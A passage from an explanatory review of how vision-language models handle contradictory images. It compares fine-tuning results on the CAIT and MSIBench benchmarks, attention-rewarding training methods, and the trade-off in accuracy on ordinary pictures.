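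Those gains are smaller than they look. The test part contains only 160 scenes, so random guessing would score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. After training, both models scored at the upper end of that range. Their F1 scores were only 0.473 and 0.498. F1 tends to be low when a model heavily favours one option, so the models may have favoured one answer letter. Training seems to have made the models less likely to choose the ordinary caption without teaching them to identify who was doing what. They didn't even learn to always choose the strange caption, a shortcut that would have scored close to 100%.

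The training for MSIBench used more varied material. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,630 exercises in locating objects, describing scenes and planning actions, none of them explicitly about illusions. They used 600 MSIBench photographs and 400 ordinary ones from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. They then tested five open models on the 304 MSIBench photographs held back from training. The table shows the scores after training, with the change in points in brackets.

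| Model | True or false | Open question | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 46.96 (+12.3) | 40.95 (+12.2) | 48.60 (+23.4) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.89 (+13.7) | 52.47 (+14.6) | 46.73 (+16.8) |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 56.66 (+11.3) | 50.83 (+8.2) | 29.91 (+10.3) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.38 (+11.7) | 52.30 (+10.7) | 46.73 (+22.4) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.20 (+22.9) | 70.56 (+19.6) | 51.40 (+18.7) |

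These gains are more convincing than CAIT's, because every model improved on all three tasks and the exercises differed from the test questions. The largest gains were in planning, where prompts had not helped open models. But four of the five models still scored below 60% on true-or-false questions. The test photographs also came from the same collection as most of the training ones, so the results show that the models can handle new examples of a familiar kind of illusion. They don't show whether the training would help with a five-legged dog or an impossible figure.

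### Training that rewards use of the image

A more general remedy would be to train models to keep using the image whatever it shows. Several methods from 2026 try to do this by countering the fading of attention to the image. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) uses similarity within the model's internal signals to estimate how strongly it is focusing on relevant parts of the image. Training then strengthens that focus and requires more of it as the response gets longer. The method relies on the finding that when models attend to the image, they usually attend to the right place.

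*Remember-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against the same problem and tests the result on mathematical and logical reasoning, general ability and visual perception. Other methods change what the model receives as it reasons. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes two of these. One reintroduces the image at critical stages and removes redundant visual tokens, and the other places visual evidence between the written steps. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* proposes storing visual evidence in a compact memory that the model can use when needed.

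Success on general tasks wouldn't show that these methods help with contradictory pictures. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 pictures of dogs, and one of the dogs has five legs. A model that always answers "four" earns 99.9% of the reward for correct answers, so the reward does little to encourage counting. An extra reward for attending to the image helps only if the model then reads the image correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered Audi badge but still miscounted its rings. Training would probably need many pictures in which the prior is wrong, mixed with ordinary ones in which it is right.

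Even then, the gains may not carry over to other kinds of contradiction. Training on drawings of animals did little for other objects in *Beyond Perception Errors*, and Khangaonkar and colleagues' training on inconsistent rooms barely helped with other tests of three-dimensional understanding. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, the follow-up to CAIT, reports the most encouraging result, a 17-point rise in Qwen3-VL-8B's CAIT score after training on text alone. What the model learned did transfer from text to images, but this doesn't show that training on reversed roles would help with extra legs, vanishing balls or impossible triangles.

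### The cost to ordinary pictures

A remedy that makes a model rely less on its prior can cause errors where the prior is right. This happened when Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore its prior knowledge of illusions, and when Motamed and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of real and implausible videos.

Training a model to reason can make it hallucinate more. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL models with the originals. On five perception tests, all eight hallucinated more than the originals, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters.

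Neither CAIT nor MSIBench reports how its prompts and fine-tuning affected accuracy on ordinary pictures. Yang and colleagues included the COCO photographs in their training to preserve the models' general abilities, but they give no scores to show whether this worked. The follow-up to CAIT tested for this effect and found almost no change in accuracy.

Even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures matters, because contradictory pictures are rare in most uses. Suppose a remedy raises accuracy on contradictory pictures from 20% to 60% and lowers it on ordinary ones from 99% to 97%. If one picture in 1,000 is contradictory, the model gains 0.4 right answers per 1,000 pictures and loses about 20. The remedy produces more right answers overall only if more than about one picture in 21 is contradictory. It could be worthwhile for a service that inspects products for defects, where odd pictures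 are common and missing one is expensive, but probably not for a general assistant.
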